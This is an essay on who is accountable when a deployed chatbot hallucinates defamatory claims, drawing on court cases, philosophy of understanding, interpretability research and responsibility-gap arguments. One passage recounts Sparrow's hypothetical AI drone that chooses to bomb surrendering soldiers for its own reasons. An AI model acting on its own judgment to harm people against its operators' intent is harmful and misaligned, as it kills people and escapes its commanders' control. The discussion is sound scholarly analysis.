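# Does a Model's Lack of Understanding Reduce or Increase Deployer Accountability?

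## Who answers for a model's output, and in what sense

Companies now build large language models into search engines, customer-service chats and many other products, and some of the text these models produce is false. When false text harms someone, people disagree about which company should answer for it. People on every side point out that the model does not understand what it writes. Some take this as a reason to go easier on the company that offered the chatbot. Others think it makes that company's position worse, or focus instead on the company that trained the model.

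In a hypothetical case, a website that lists local tradespeople has a chatbot that answers visitors' questions about them. The website pays to use another company's model for the chatbot. A customer asks whether a builder is reliable, and the chatbot falsely replies that he has a conviction for fraud. The customer hires someone else, and the builder finds out why some weeks later.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, says something close to this happened to it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. Former customers said they had found a claim through Google searches that the firm had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, although no government had ever sued it.

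### How a model comes to write a falsehood

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of words, as Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, define it. In practice it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small steps:

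P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here each x is a token, and the bar means "given". The developer trains the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a vast body of text, mostly from the web. In the builder's case, "the text so far" consists of hidden instructions, any documents the system has looked up, and the customer's question. No step in this process compares the finished sentence with court records. If text about unreliable builders often goes on to mention fraud convictions, a fraud conviction may be a likely continuation, whatever this builder has done.

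A database with no entry for the builder would return nothing, whereas a language model always returns something, according to Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models. They grant that chatbots hedge and sometimes decline to answer, but say that the tone of a reply doesn't reliably show whether anything supports it. A false statement that a model invents and presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

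A model can make false statements even when it is given good documents. In April 2025 the website chatbot of Aesthetify, a German practice for cosmetic treatments, falsely stated that its two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked further questions, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. The practice's website had never called them specialists, and Aesthetify said the chatbot had been trained only on the practice's own web pages and FAQs. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW took the company to court.

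Chaturvedi and colleagues also cite two mathematical results which suggest that the problem will not simply go away. The first concerns calibrated models, whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training text. Such a model must hallucinate at a rate no lower than the share of facts that appear only once in that text. Facts about a small-town builder are very likely to be of that kind, if they appear at all. By the second result, any computable language model has some inputs on which it must hallucinate, whatever its size or data. Neither rules out large improvements (a developer can give up some calibration in exchange for fewer inventions, for instance), and neither gives an error rate for any product on sale. For that one needs tests. Some from early 2026 found mistakes in roughly a tenth of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, according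 to Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*

### The parties

The *developer* is the company that trains and supplies a model. The *deployer*, which is the directory in the invented case, is the company that offers the model to users in its own service. The *user* is the customer who typed the question. The *person harmed* is the builder, who never used the chatbot or agreed to anyone's terms of use. In real arrangements, a contractor often fits the model to the deployer's website, as one did for Aesthetify.

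Other writers divide these roles differently. Under the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is a company that either develops an AI system or model or has it developed and offers it under its own name, so the directory might count as a provider too. Sadeddine and colleagues found this inconvenient and separated the two roles, though they note that the same company usually fills both.

That overlap between developer and deployer affects how much one can learn from the courts. Google trains the models behind its AI Overviews and chatbots, and OpenAI trains those behind ChatGPT, so each is both developer and deployer. The two companies are the defendants in most of the cases that judges have ruled on: *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host's unsuccessful claim in Georgia; the activist Robby Starbuck's claim against Google in Delaware; and a claim against Google by James Keene, a self-described former FBI operative.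 Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene was still adding allegations in October 2026.

The same goes for the best-known German ruling, LG München I (2026). In May of that year, a regional court in Munich barred Google from repeating false claims in AI Overviews that linked two publishers to subscription scams. The judges attributed the text to Google because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and alone had influence over the algorithms. The directory has also introduced an AI and offered it to users, but it has no influence over how the developer trained the model. The case did not require the judges to decide whether introducing and offering the AI would have been enough.

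Rulings on companies that merely put a chatbot on their own website are much scarcer. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) discusses two: the Higher Regional Court of Hamm's Aesthetify judgment of May 2026 and a 2024 Canadian decision on an airline's chatbot. Aesthetify lost, though CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final and open to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. It is the closest real case to the directory's, but not a very close one. Aesthetify's chatbot made false claims about the company's own doctors, to the company's advantage, and the association sued under a statute on unfair competition. In the directory's case, the builder has no connection to the business and is complaining about his reputation.

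### Blame, answerability and liability

"Accountability" is the general word for having to answer for a harm, and it covers at least three things that can come apart.

Moral blame is a judgement on how someone behaved. Suppose a manager at the directory saw the chatbot invent criminal records during testing and launched it anyway to meet a deadline. The builder could fairly resent that, whether or not he went to court.

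Answerability is a duty to explain and justify what happened, and it can exist without blame. The builder can ask the directory how the sentence came about, who tested the chatbot and what will now change, and he seems entitled to a reply even if everyone there was careful. Chaturvedi and colleagues take their account of answerability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain its conduct, and the forum may ask questions and pass judgement, perhaps with consequences. The forum could be the builder, a regulator or a court. Chaturvedi and colleagues add that, in practice, nobody can explain or correct an output without some way of spotting that it is wrong.

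Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or to stop causing it. A court might order the directory to pay the builder for the lost job, or forbid it to repeat the accusation.

Aesthetify's conduct shows how much the last two can differ. When it received the association's warning letter, it switched the chatbot off at once and had it reworked so that it could no longer call the doctors specialists. It also admitted that the answers were wrong, describing them as a regrettable technical oversight. But it refused to pay the association's costs of 260 euros or sign a binding promise to refrain in future, and the lawsuit was about those two refusals.

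### The levels of legal fault

Fault is the state of mind or lack of care that some legal rules require for liability. Liability rules can be roughly ranked by how much the claimant has to prove.

Strict liability is the bottom level and does not depend on fault. The Munich judges worked at this level, applying a provision of the German Civil Code under which a person who causes an unlawful interference with someone's rights can be ordered to stop. In principle, the builder could seek such an order even against a directory that had tested its chatbot with great care. Fault matters only if the defendant disobeys the order. Under the Hamm judgment, Aesthetify faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each *culpable* breach.

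The next test is negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. A court would compare what the directory did with what a careful directory would have done, such as trying out a few hundred names before launch or blocking replies about criminal records. It would give considerable weight to what the staff could have foreseen, whether or not they thought of the danger. In the United States, a private person or business suing for defamation can often succeed by proving negligence. Futurism's *Pants on Fire* reports that Wolf River Electric is probably obscure enough to benefit from this rule, and the builder presumably is too.

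The two top rungs, recklessness and knowledge, refer to a state of mind. A reckless defendant goes ahead despite being aware that the statement is probably false, while a defendant with knowledge is aware that it *is* false. If the builder sends the directory proof of his clean record, and the staff who read it leave the chatbot as it was, they move much higher on the ladder. American defamation law groups these two rungs under the name "actual malice", which does not require spite. Public figures must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains.

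The relevant state of mind is the defendant's. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware ruling that let Starbuck's case go forward, Adams (2026) repeats the Supreme Court's formula that the claimant must show the *defendant* spoke with knowledge or reckless disregard. For a company, that means what its people knew. Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbot itself admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. The judge would not rule out, before any evidence was in, that the chatbot can "review and understand its own programming", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Even on this theory, the chatbot's reply is evidence about Google's intentions, and the chatbot's own intentions are not at issue.

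### Three inferences

The claim that a model does not understand can mean several things, such as that it has no beliefs or that it cannot check its words against the world. People draw at least three different conclusions about the deployer's accountability from this claim.

On the first view, the deployer is excused. At its strongest, the argument is that a company is at fault only for what its people decided or could have foreseen, and nobody at the directory decided on, or could have predicted, a sentence that a program without understanding assembled from probabilities. Aesthetify made nearly this argument in Hamm. It said that the chatbot worked autonomously on the basis of statistical probability, so no human decision lay behind its statements, and that the company had no reason to expect these particular errors. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI made a related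 argument in *Walters*, suggesting that "probabilistic" outputs are never really factual assertions. Air Canada, the airline in the Canadian case, sought the same excuse with an opposite argument, which credited the software with more agency than almost anyone thinks it has. Schneier and Sanders quote its claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

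The second conclusion is that the deployer answers for more. Since the model cannot tell a true accusation from a false one, the company that chose to put it before the public has to do so, and should answer for whatever gets through, including mistakes that a competent employee would never have made. Schneier and Sanders are on this side. They call AI agents "agents of the person or organization that deploys them" and reject what they term the excuse of faulty AI. But they ask only that a company answer for a chatbot no less than it would for a human writer. The judges in Hamm gave a reason that could support asking for more. In a passage they added in case their main reasoning failed, they wrote that a conscientious company would have found it obvious, before launch, that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer to such a predictable question.

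On the third view, the developer answers for everything. Only the developer could have made the model better at telling truth from falsehood, because the directory can neither inspect nor retrain it, so the developer should bear the whole loss. In an opinion article for Live Science, *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) calls for the companies that make chatbots to be held accountable for the harms they cause. Holding the developer *alone* accountable requires a further premise, and the Munich judges' remark about who has influence over the algorithms could supply one. Aesthetify tried a similar argument one stage down the supply chain when it pointed out that an outside firm had developed, configured and trained its chatbot.

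## What it means to say that a model does not understand

All three conclusions start from the sentence "the model does not understand", and people who accept the sentence often mean different things by it. It can stand for at least four claims:

- *Meaning*: the model does not grasp what its words mean. It can write "fraud" without having any idea of fraud.
- *Truth*: what the model writes does not depend on whether it is true. The chatbot would be as likely to give the builder a conviction whether or not he had one.
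- *Error*: the model does not recognise when it is wrong or has nothing to go on.
- *Moral reasons*: the model does not see the harm to the builder as a reason to hold back.

Each can be true while the others are false. A pocket calculator grasps no meanings, yet its results depend reliably on the sums. An honest witness with a bad memory grasps meanings but cannot tell which of his memories are wrong.

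Writers on AI often fail to separate these claims. In *Irresponsible Counselors*, an article about people who ask chatbots for personal advice, Bertina and Shakeri (2026) start from the fact that developers train models to match text. Within a few lines they also claim that a model does not seek truth and has no explicit internal model of the world. They conclude that users are taking advice from something with no subject behind it that understands, and that it is unclear who is responsible for that advice. All of these claims may be true, but each needs its own evidence. The claim about responsibility concerns companies and institutions, so it cannot be established by examining a model's internals.

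### Meaning

The best-known argument that programs don't understand meaning comes from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), which responded to work at Yale on programs that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he did not eat it. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand either.

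A common reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and the whole system, with its rule books and scratch paper, does understand Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what any symbol meant. Some defenders of the reply say that he would then contain a subsystem that understands Chinese, although he does not. Searle objects that their only ground for saying so is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough to show understanding is the question in dispute.

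It matters for the builder that the room gives *good* answers. With good enough rules, Searle could tell a Chinese-speaking customer exactly which local builders have convictions. A lack of understanding in his sense therefore doesn't explain the false accusation, or even make one likely. For the same reason, no test of a chatbot's replies could show whether it understands in this sense. Searle thinks understanding depends on the causal powers of brains, and a court has no way to detect those in a computer.

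Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, however much text it sees. They define meaning as a link between linguistic form and something outside language. They imagine one model that trains on all the Java code on GitHub, but never on what the programs do, and is then asked to run a program. They imagine another that trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photos, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They use these obviously unfair tests to show that the training data lack what the tests demand.

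Bender and Koller restrict this conclusion to training on form alone. They accept that a system could conceivably learn some meaning from photos paired with text or from data that mark how two pieces of text are related. Developers now train many models on captioned images, human ratings and the results of running code, so the original argument doesn't apply to most commercial chatbots. Bender and Koller also say that if a model trained only on form learned to translate accurately, that would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Like Searle, they allow that a system might perform very well without grasping meaning.

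Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, have found structures that look more like concepts than like word counts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) brings many of these findings together. A team at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was a description, a text in another language or a photograph. The pattern responded at full strength only to that bridge. To test whether it affected the model's answers, the team forced it to ten times its normal maximum. When then asked about its physical form, the model described itself as the bridge instead of answering that it had none.

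Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models have a functional analogue of conceptual understanding. They also think that models connect concepts to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and sometimes discover the general rule behind many facts. These conclusions rest on their starting assumption that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. Searle would presumably reply that the bridge pattern is one more symbol. The experiments are strong evidence against the cruder view that a model merely tallies which words follow which. But they don't show that the model used a concept to produce any particular answer, since it also relies on memorised text and shallow shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz think this mixture affects how far anyone can trust the model.

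The dispute about meaning could affect whether a model ever asserts anything, and so whether it would make sense to hold the model to its words. It has much less to do with the directory's responsibility, because the customer understood the sentence about fraud and the builder lost the job as a result.

### Truth

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes liars, who must keep track of the truth to lead others away from it, from bullshitters, who do not care whether what they say is true. Some philosophers consider language models bullshitters. They argue that a model is indifferent to truth because either it has no intentions, and so cannot intend to tell the truth, or it has intentions of a sort, acquired through training that selected for human-sounding text. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests a lapse in a system that normally perceives the world,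 whereas a model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones.

Those who call models bullshitters are right about the process, so an invented conviction need not look like a malfunction to anyone, including the directory's staff. Their argument from intentions is weaker. A thermometer doesn't intend to tell the truth either, but its reading depends on the temperature, which is all people want from it. They grant that a model may do better than chance, because true sentences are often more likely, and reply that accuracy is different from *concern* for truth. That is true, but the builder would have the same complaint if the chatbot had cared about the truth and still made the false claim.

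The premise about training is also dated. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a model's training task reveals little about how the model comes to perform it. Some developers also now train directly for accuracy. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports that the training of Meta's Llama 3 models included a stage that produced refusals for questions the model had been answering confidently and wrongly.

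The directory could find out for itself whether its chatbot's replies depend on the facts. It could take builders whose court records it knows, ask about each of them, and compare how often the chatbot reports a conviction for those who have one and for those who don't. If the two rates are equal, the chatbot isn't tracking the truth about convictions at all. If they differ, it is tracking the truth to some degree, which may still not be enough. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one builder in 200 has a fraud conviction, and that the chatbot reports 90% of the real convictions and makes one up for 1% of the builders with clean records. Among 20,000 builders it would report 90 real convictions and 199 false ones:

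share of reported convictions that are false = 199 / (90 + 199) ≈ 69%

This chatbot is 90 times as likely to report a conviction for a guilty builder as for an innocent one. Most of its accusations are still false, because innocent builders are far more common.

The charge of bullshit is about the model, so it does not prove that the deployer is legally at fault, even though indifference to truth sounds a lot like recklessness. The charge does bear on moral blame, since a person who passes on a machine's text without caring whether it is true is a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense, whether or not the machine is one. That description would fit people at the directory if they knew figures like those above and left the chatbot running.

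### Error

Someone who doesn't know whether a builder has a criminal record will usually notice that she doesn't know. To find out whether a model does anything similar, researchers have to check whether something inside it distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't, and then whether this affects what it writes.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, did both with ten fairly small models. They drew 1,000 questions from each of three collections that mix answerable and unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no definite answer, some concern a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and some require several steps of reasoning for which one document is missing. Before a model wrote anything, the researchers compared its scores for possible first tokens. They took the highest-scoring one that would begin an answer and the highest-scoring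 one that would begin an admission such as "I don't know", and subtracted:

Δ = (best score for answering) − (best score for abstaining)

If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of Δ matched what the models then did.

Δ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher Δ about 81% of the time, averaged over models and collections, compared with 50% by chance. So the models carried information about what they could not answer, but they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

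The researchers then found that a small share of the models' components, typically about 5%, had the most influence on this decision. Components that push towards answering tend to act early in the computation. Those that push towards abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the earlier effect. Strengthening the late components cut unwarranted answers from about 30% to 20%, but raised needless refusals from 32% to about 42%. A small separate program that read the components individually worked much better. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models on their own, and needless refusals fell to 13%.

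Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. But they studied only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones, and the builder's case could be either. If the chatbot was working from documents that don't mention court records, the case resembles the unanswerable questions in the study. If the model was drawing on what it had absorbed in training, these results provide little evidence about the case.

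Kazei gives reasons for caution about such experiments. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal state whether its coming answer will be right. The probe may score well just by detecting features of the question, such as a very recent year, that make a wrong answer likely whatever is happening inside the model. Kazei therefore compared probes with classifiers that had no access to the model's internal state. On two standard sets of questions, access to the internal state of Llama 3.2 3B improved predictions by 21 to 25 percentage points. For Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, the improvement was less than half of that on one set and less than a fifth on the other. On a set of 784 questions that Kazei wrote, all 147 of the Qwen model's refusals concerned events after its training data ended, so it was apparently reacting to dates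 rather than to its own ignorance. Llama's extra training in when to refuse may explain the difference. If so, developers have some control over how well a model detects its own errors.

Earlier research that Kazei summarises suggests how a chatbot might go wrong about a person in particular. In some models, signals that mark a name as familiar suppress the tendency to decline. A builder whose name came up just often enough in the training text to seem familiar, without any facts attached, would be in an unlucky position. (All of these signals are much cruder than an ability to report on the model's own design, which Starbuck attributes to Google's chatbot.)

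### Ability and reliability

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) shows why an absurd mistake does not prove that a model understands nothing, though people often treat it as proof. The study tested 18 models several times on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, a question similar to Bender and Koller's about jumping dogs. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and they succeeded at least once in every family. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%.

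Ability is what a model can do, and reliability is how consistently it does it. In people, ability usually implies reliability, so a clerk who reads a court register correctly on Monday can usually do it again on Tuesday. That inference is unsafe for models. A model that has just counted a set of mugs correctly may fail when someone rephrases the question, and a model that miscounts them may still be able to count them.

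For a deployer, reliability matters more. At 97% accuracy, 10,000 answers would contain about 300 errors. The directory would learn very little from a few successful trials before launch, because if errors are independent, a model with that accuracy would answer twenty questions in a row correctly more than half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). Testing it on three hundred questions would almost certainly reveal some errors. These figures are only illustrative. Kelly and colleagues selected starting questions that at least one leading model had already got wrong, and nearly three-quarters of the remaining errors involved images, so their results don't measure the error rate of a text chatbot in ordinary use.

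### Moral reasons

A careful employee would want more evidence before calling a builder a fraudster than before giving out his opening hours. Testers could check whether a chatbot behaves as if it made that distinction by varying how much harm a statement could do, keeping the evidence equally strong, and seeing whether the replies became more cautious. A good result would be useful, but it would revive the dispute about meaning, this time over whether the chatbot grasps moral reasons or just reflects its training on text by people who do. One can imagine Searle in his room following rules for moral caution without grasping the reasons for them.

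This claim bears most directly on moral blame. On a common philosophical view, people deserve blame only if they can recognise moral reasons and act on them, which is why nobody blames a toddler for repeating a slander. If a model cannot do this, it makes no sense to blame it, but how much blame the people at the directory deserve remains an open question.

### What a rule needs to know

A court can decide who pays for the builder's lost job without settling most of this. An order like the one made in Munich requires none of the four claims. The useful fact for negligence is that the chatbot sometimes makes things up about people without stopping itself or giving any warning. The directory could measure this by asking the chatbot about builders who don't exist and counting how often it supplies a history. Testing firms already publish guessing rates for models on sale. The Hamm judges' fallback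 argument, about predictable questions, required only this kind of fact.

A rule that depended on whether models grasp meaning would work badly. Each side in a dispute could find a philosopher to support it, and no further test of the chatbot would show which side was right. The rule would also pick out the wrong products, because whether a chatbot grasps meaning does not determine how accurate it is or how often it defames people.

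Moral blame, too, often doesn't depend on whether the model understood. The manager who ignored the criminal records the chatbot invented in testing is to blame because of what she knew, and she would be no less to blame if the chatbot turned out to have understood every word.

The error claim is measurable but not easy to apply. Models differ widely, as the range from 11% to 41% shows, and a change of wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A figure for the developer's model may not hold once the directory has added its own instructions and documents. Finding out how often the directory's chatbot invents convictions requires testing the service as customers use it, which the directory is well placed to do.

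### If models do understand

Even if Beckmann and Queloz are right that models have something like concepts, the accusation against the builder is still false, and he still lost the job because of it. The directory could no longer describe its chatbot's output as mere word statistics, but little else would change. If models become more accurate, they will harm fewer people. But customers will probably also check less, so the few people a chatbot still falsely accuses may find it harder to convince anyone that the accusation is false.

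Better recognition of errors would change more, and companies would not welcome all of the changes. If a signal inside the model had marked the answer about the builder as unsupported, someone could have used it to hold the answer back. The small program that Nguyen and colleagues built suggests that this is feasible for whoever can read the model's internal activity. The developer can read it, but the directory would need the developer to send a warning with each reply. A directory that ignored such warnings would have a much weaker excuse than one whose model gave none. A deployer's plea that its model cannot recognise mistakes therefore has some merit, because the deployer had less chance of catching this particular one, though it could still have blocked the whole subject of criminal records.

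A model that grasped moral reasons might deserve some blame of its own. It would resemble a human employee, who knows what his words mean, can often tell when he is guessing, and can see why a false accusation is wrong. Companies are accountable for much of what such employees write at work.

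## The argument that no one is responsible

An employee who told a customer that the builder was a convicted fraudster would be an obvious person to blame. If a chatbot that cannot recognise moral reasons says the same thing, neither the chatbot nor the people at the directory are obvious candidates for blame, since none of those people wrote the sentence or knew it was coming. Some philosophers think cases like this can leave a *responsibility gap*, which is a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although no one meets the conditions for it.

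### Machines that learn

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) brought the term into the debate about learning machines. He begins with ordinary machines, whose manuals describe what they will do in normal use so that operators can decide how to use them. For a candle, common knowledge of how candles behave serves the same purpose. A man who burns down his house with a candle is therefore responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because the user cannot plan for that.

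Matthias thinks that neither party has this kind of control over a learning machine. His argument has six steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives in the light of them.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it runs, and often stores what it has learned in a form that nobody can read.
3. So nobody who makes or operates one can, even in principle, predict and control what it will do in a particular situation.
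4. So it is unfair to hold the maker or the operator responsible for what it does.
5. Society must therefore either give up such machines or accept harms for which no one is responsible.
6. Giving them up is not a realistic option.

One of his examples is a group of lifts in an office tower that learn from the building's traffic. They leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the overall waiting time will eventually approach a minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a small child.

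The directory's chatbot fits only part of this. Matthias's lifts never stop learning, so last month's tests may not hold today. A language model usually doesn't learn while it is in use because, as Bertina and Shakeri note, its internal numbers are fixed. Until the developer replaces the model, the directory can test it and expect a similar error rate on similar questions. Step 6 is even less convincing here. Matthias has in mind tasks such as planetary exploration and traffic control, which he thinks simpler programs cannot perform, but the directory could replace its chatbot with an ordinary web page about each builder. His point about unreadable storage does apply, because nobody at the directory can look up what the model has absorbed about the builder. They can only ask it questions and read its answers.

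Matthias also says that errors are unavoidable in machines that learn by trial and error, and that their creator must explicitly permit them so that the machines can improve. This is a difficulty for the argument, because someone who explicitly permits errors knows that there will be some. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic, such as that 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. But step 1 doesn't require a guarantee. In another footnote he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without a proper warning, but he sets this aside as a different point. That point is close to the main one for the directory, which chose to put a chatbot in front of customers.

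### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar gap by ruling out each candidate for responsibility. He imagines a pilotless aircraft, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It does so for reasons of its own, such as that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a targeting error. Sparrow asks who could fairly be tried for the war crime.

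Sparrow considers the programmers first. They are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people, whoever sends it into battle anyway has accepted that risk. The more autonomous the weapon is, the more its choices can differ from what its programmers predicted or encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

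Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, since they already do so when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts the comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable but rejects it for one that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what the weapon does but don't determine it.

The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks that responsibility makes sense only where punishment does, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way that could move other people to sympathy or remorse. No existing or planned weapon comes close to having that capacity. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths. So of the two options in Matthias's fifth step, Sparrow chooses to give up the machines, at least in war.

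Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough that the commander doesn't control him but too immature to bear the responsibility. Sparrow places the responsibility gap between full moral agents, who answer for themselves, and things with little or no autonomy. When one of those things causes harm, the person who put it there is responsible, if anyone is.

Sparrow's argument does not help anyone who wants to excuse the directory because its chatbot understands nothing. His middle region is for machines that act on something like beliefs, desires and values of their own, and he says that mere randomness does not count as autonomy. A chatbot that only strings probable words together would belong near the bottom of his scale, with the artillery shells, and the directory would be responsible because it deployed the chatbot. To place the chatbot in the middle region,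 the directory's defender would have to argue that it understands more than people think. Sparrow admits that the region has fuzzy edges, and someone persuaded by the evidence that models have concepts might place a chatbot just inside, but that would weaken the defender's claim that the chatbot does not understand.

### Blaming the machine and excusing the people

The argument for a responsibility gap needs two premises: that the machine is not an appropriate target of blame, and that the people behind it have an excuse. Lack of understanding supports the first, at least if it includes an inability to recognise moral reasons. The second needs separate support, which Matthias and Sparrow both base on people's inability to predict or control what the machine does.

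The premises that a model lacks understanding and that its deployer can't predict it are logically independent. Pocket calculators and dice both understand nothing, but only the calculator is predictable. A new employee understands what he says and may still surprise his manager. Matthias says his argument doesn't depend on whether artificial intelligence is real intelligence, because the responsibility gap concerns the human side of the relationship.

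Lack of understanding might still make a machine harder to predict. People predict one another largely by assuming that others understand what they are saying. A manager can be fairly sure that a clerk who knows what "fraud" means will not invent a conviction just to have something to say. She can also tell him to be careful about people's reputations and expect him to apply this to cases she never mentioned. Neither assumption is safe with a chatbot, so the directory may well find its chatbot's mistakes harder to predict than a clerk's.

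But this helps only a deployer who thought the chatbot was something like a clerk. One who knows that it lacks understanding also knows not to rely on those assumptions, and has a reason to expect strange mistakes, even though the lack of understanding makes each particular mistake harder to foresee. This is why Aesthetify's two pleas in Hamm are hard to reconcile. If its chatbot ran on statistical probability alone, the company had some reason to expect confident falsehoods, even if it could not have guessed that they would be about medical specialisms.

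### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Critics of the gap say that this second, more general foresight is enough. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel, and badly injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car during the seizure and didn't know when one would come, but he knew that one might, was able to weigh the risk, and chose to drive. The chapter treats the occupant of a self-driving car in the same way. He knows, or ought to know, that cars hit people, even though he can't say when or where the car will hit someone.

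The directory seems to be in the same position as the driver. The Hamm judges' point about predictable questions also applies to it, because customers were bound to ask whether a builder was reliable, and a criminal record is an obvious thing to include in the answer.

However, the chapter moves too quickly from here to blame. It says that people who take a risk accept that others may punish them if the harm occurs. But every driver knows that cars kill cyclists, and we don't think a careful driver deserves punishment when a cyclist swerves into his path. The epileptic driver is different because his risk was unusually high, and perhaps because he could have taken the bus. If the directory foresaw the kind of harm, it can't claim that it had no idea. Whether it deserves blame also depends on how likely the harm was, how bad it would be for the builder, and what the directory could have done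 about it cheaply.

### Control over a risk

Matthias and Sparrow could reply that knowledge without control is not enough. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that the person in command does have control, though over something more general than the particular harm. On his definition, a person has control over whether an outcome *x* occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

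- if she gave it, *x* would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if she did not give it, *x* would not occur in any of them.

A commander who tells an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets does not control, in this sense, whether it bombs a particular column of soldiers, because in some very similar situations it would bomb something else, or nothing. She does control whether there is a drone in the air that may bomb someone by mistake. Similarly, the directory does not control whether its chatbot accuses this particular builder, but it does control whether builders in general risk being accused.

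The difference between the two can be very large. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the chatbot makes up a conviction for one builder in 2,000, and answers questions about 10,000 different builders, all with clean records. If the errors are independent, then:

chance for any one builder = 1/2,000 = 0.05%

chance that it accuses at least one = 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Nobody could have picked out the victim, but it was nearly certain that there would be one.

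Himmelreich acknowledges that three claims cannot all be true: that the commander had no control over the particular bombing, that responsibility requires control, and that she is responsible for that bombing. He rejects the third, but holds that she is responsible for taking the risk and has to justify having taken it. To make this seem less strange, he describes a killer who runs a machine that randomly picks one of two captives and kills him. The killer had no control over which captive died, yet nobody would excuse him. Other philosophers reject one of the other two claims. Some use a weaker definition of control, and some think people can be responsible for outcomes that depend on luck.

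A defender of the gap may say that Himmelreich has conceded the point, since on his view nobody is responsible for the accusation against this builder. That seems to me a gap only in the sense that there is a harm for which no one is responsible. The same would be true of any harm that comes from a gamble, including the random killing, and it has nothing to do with learning machines.

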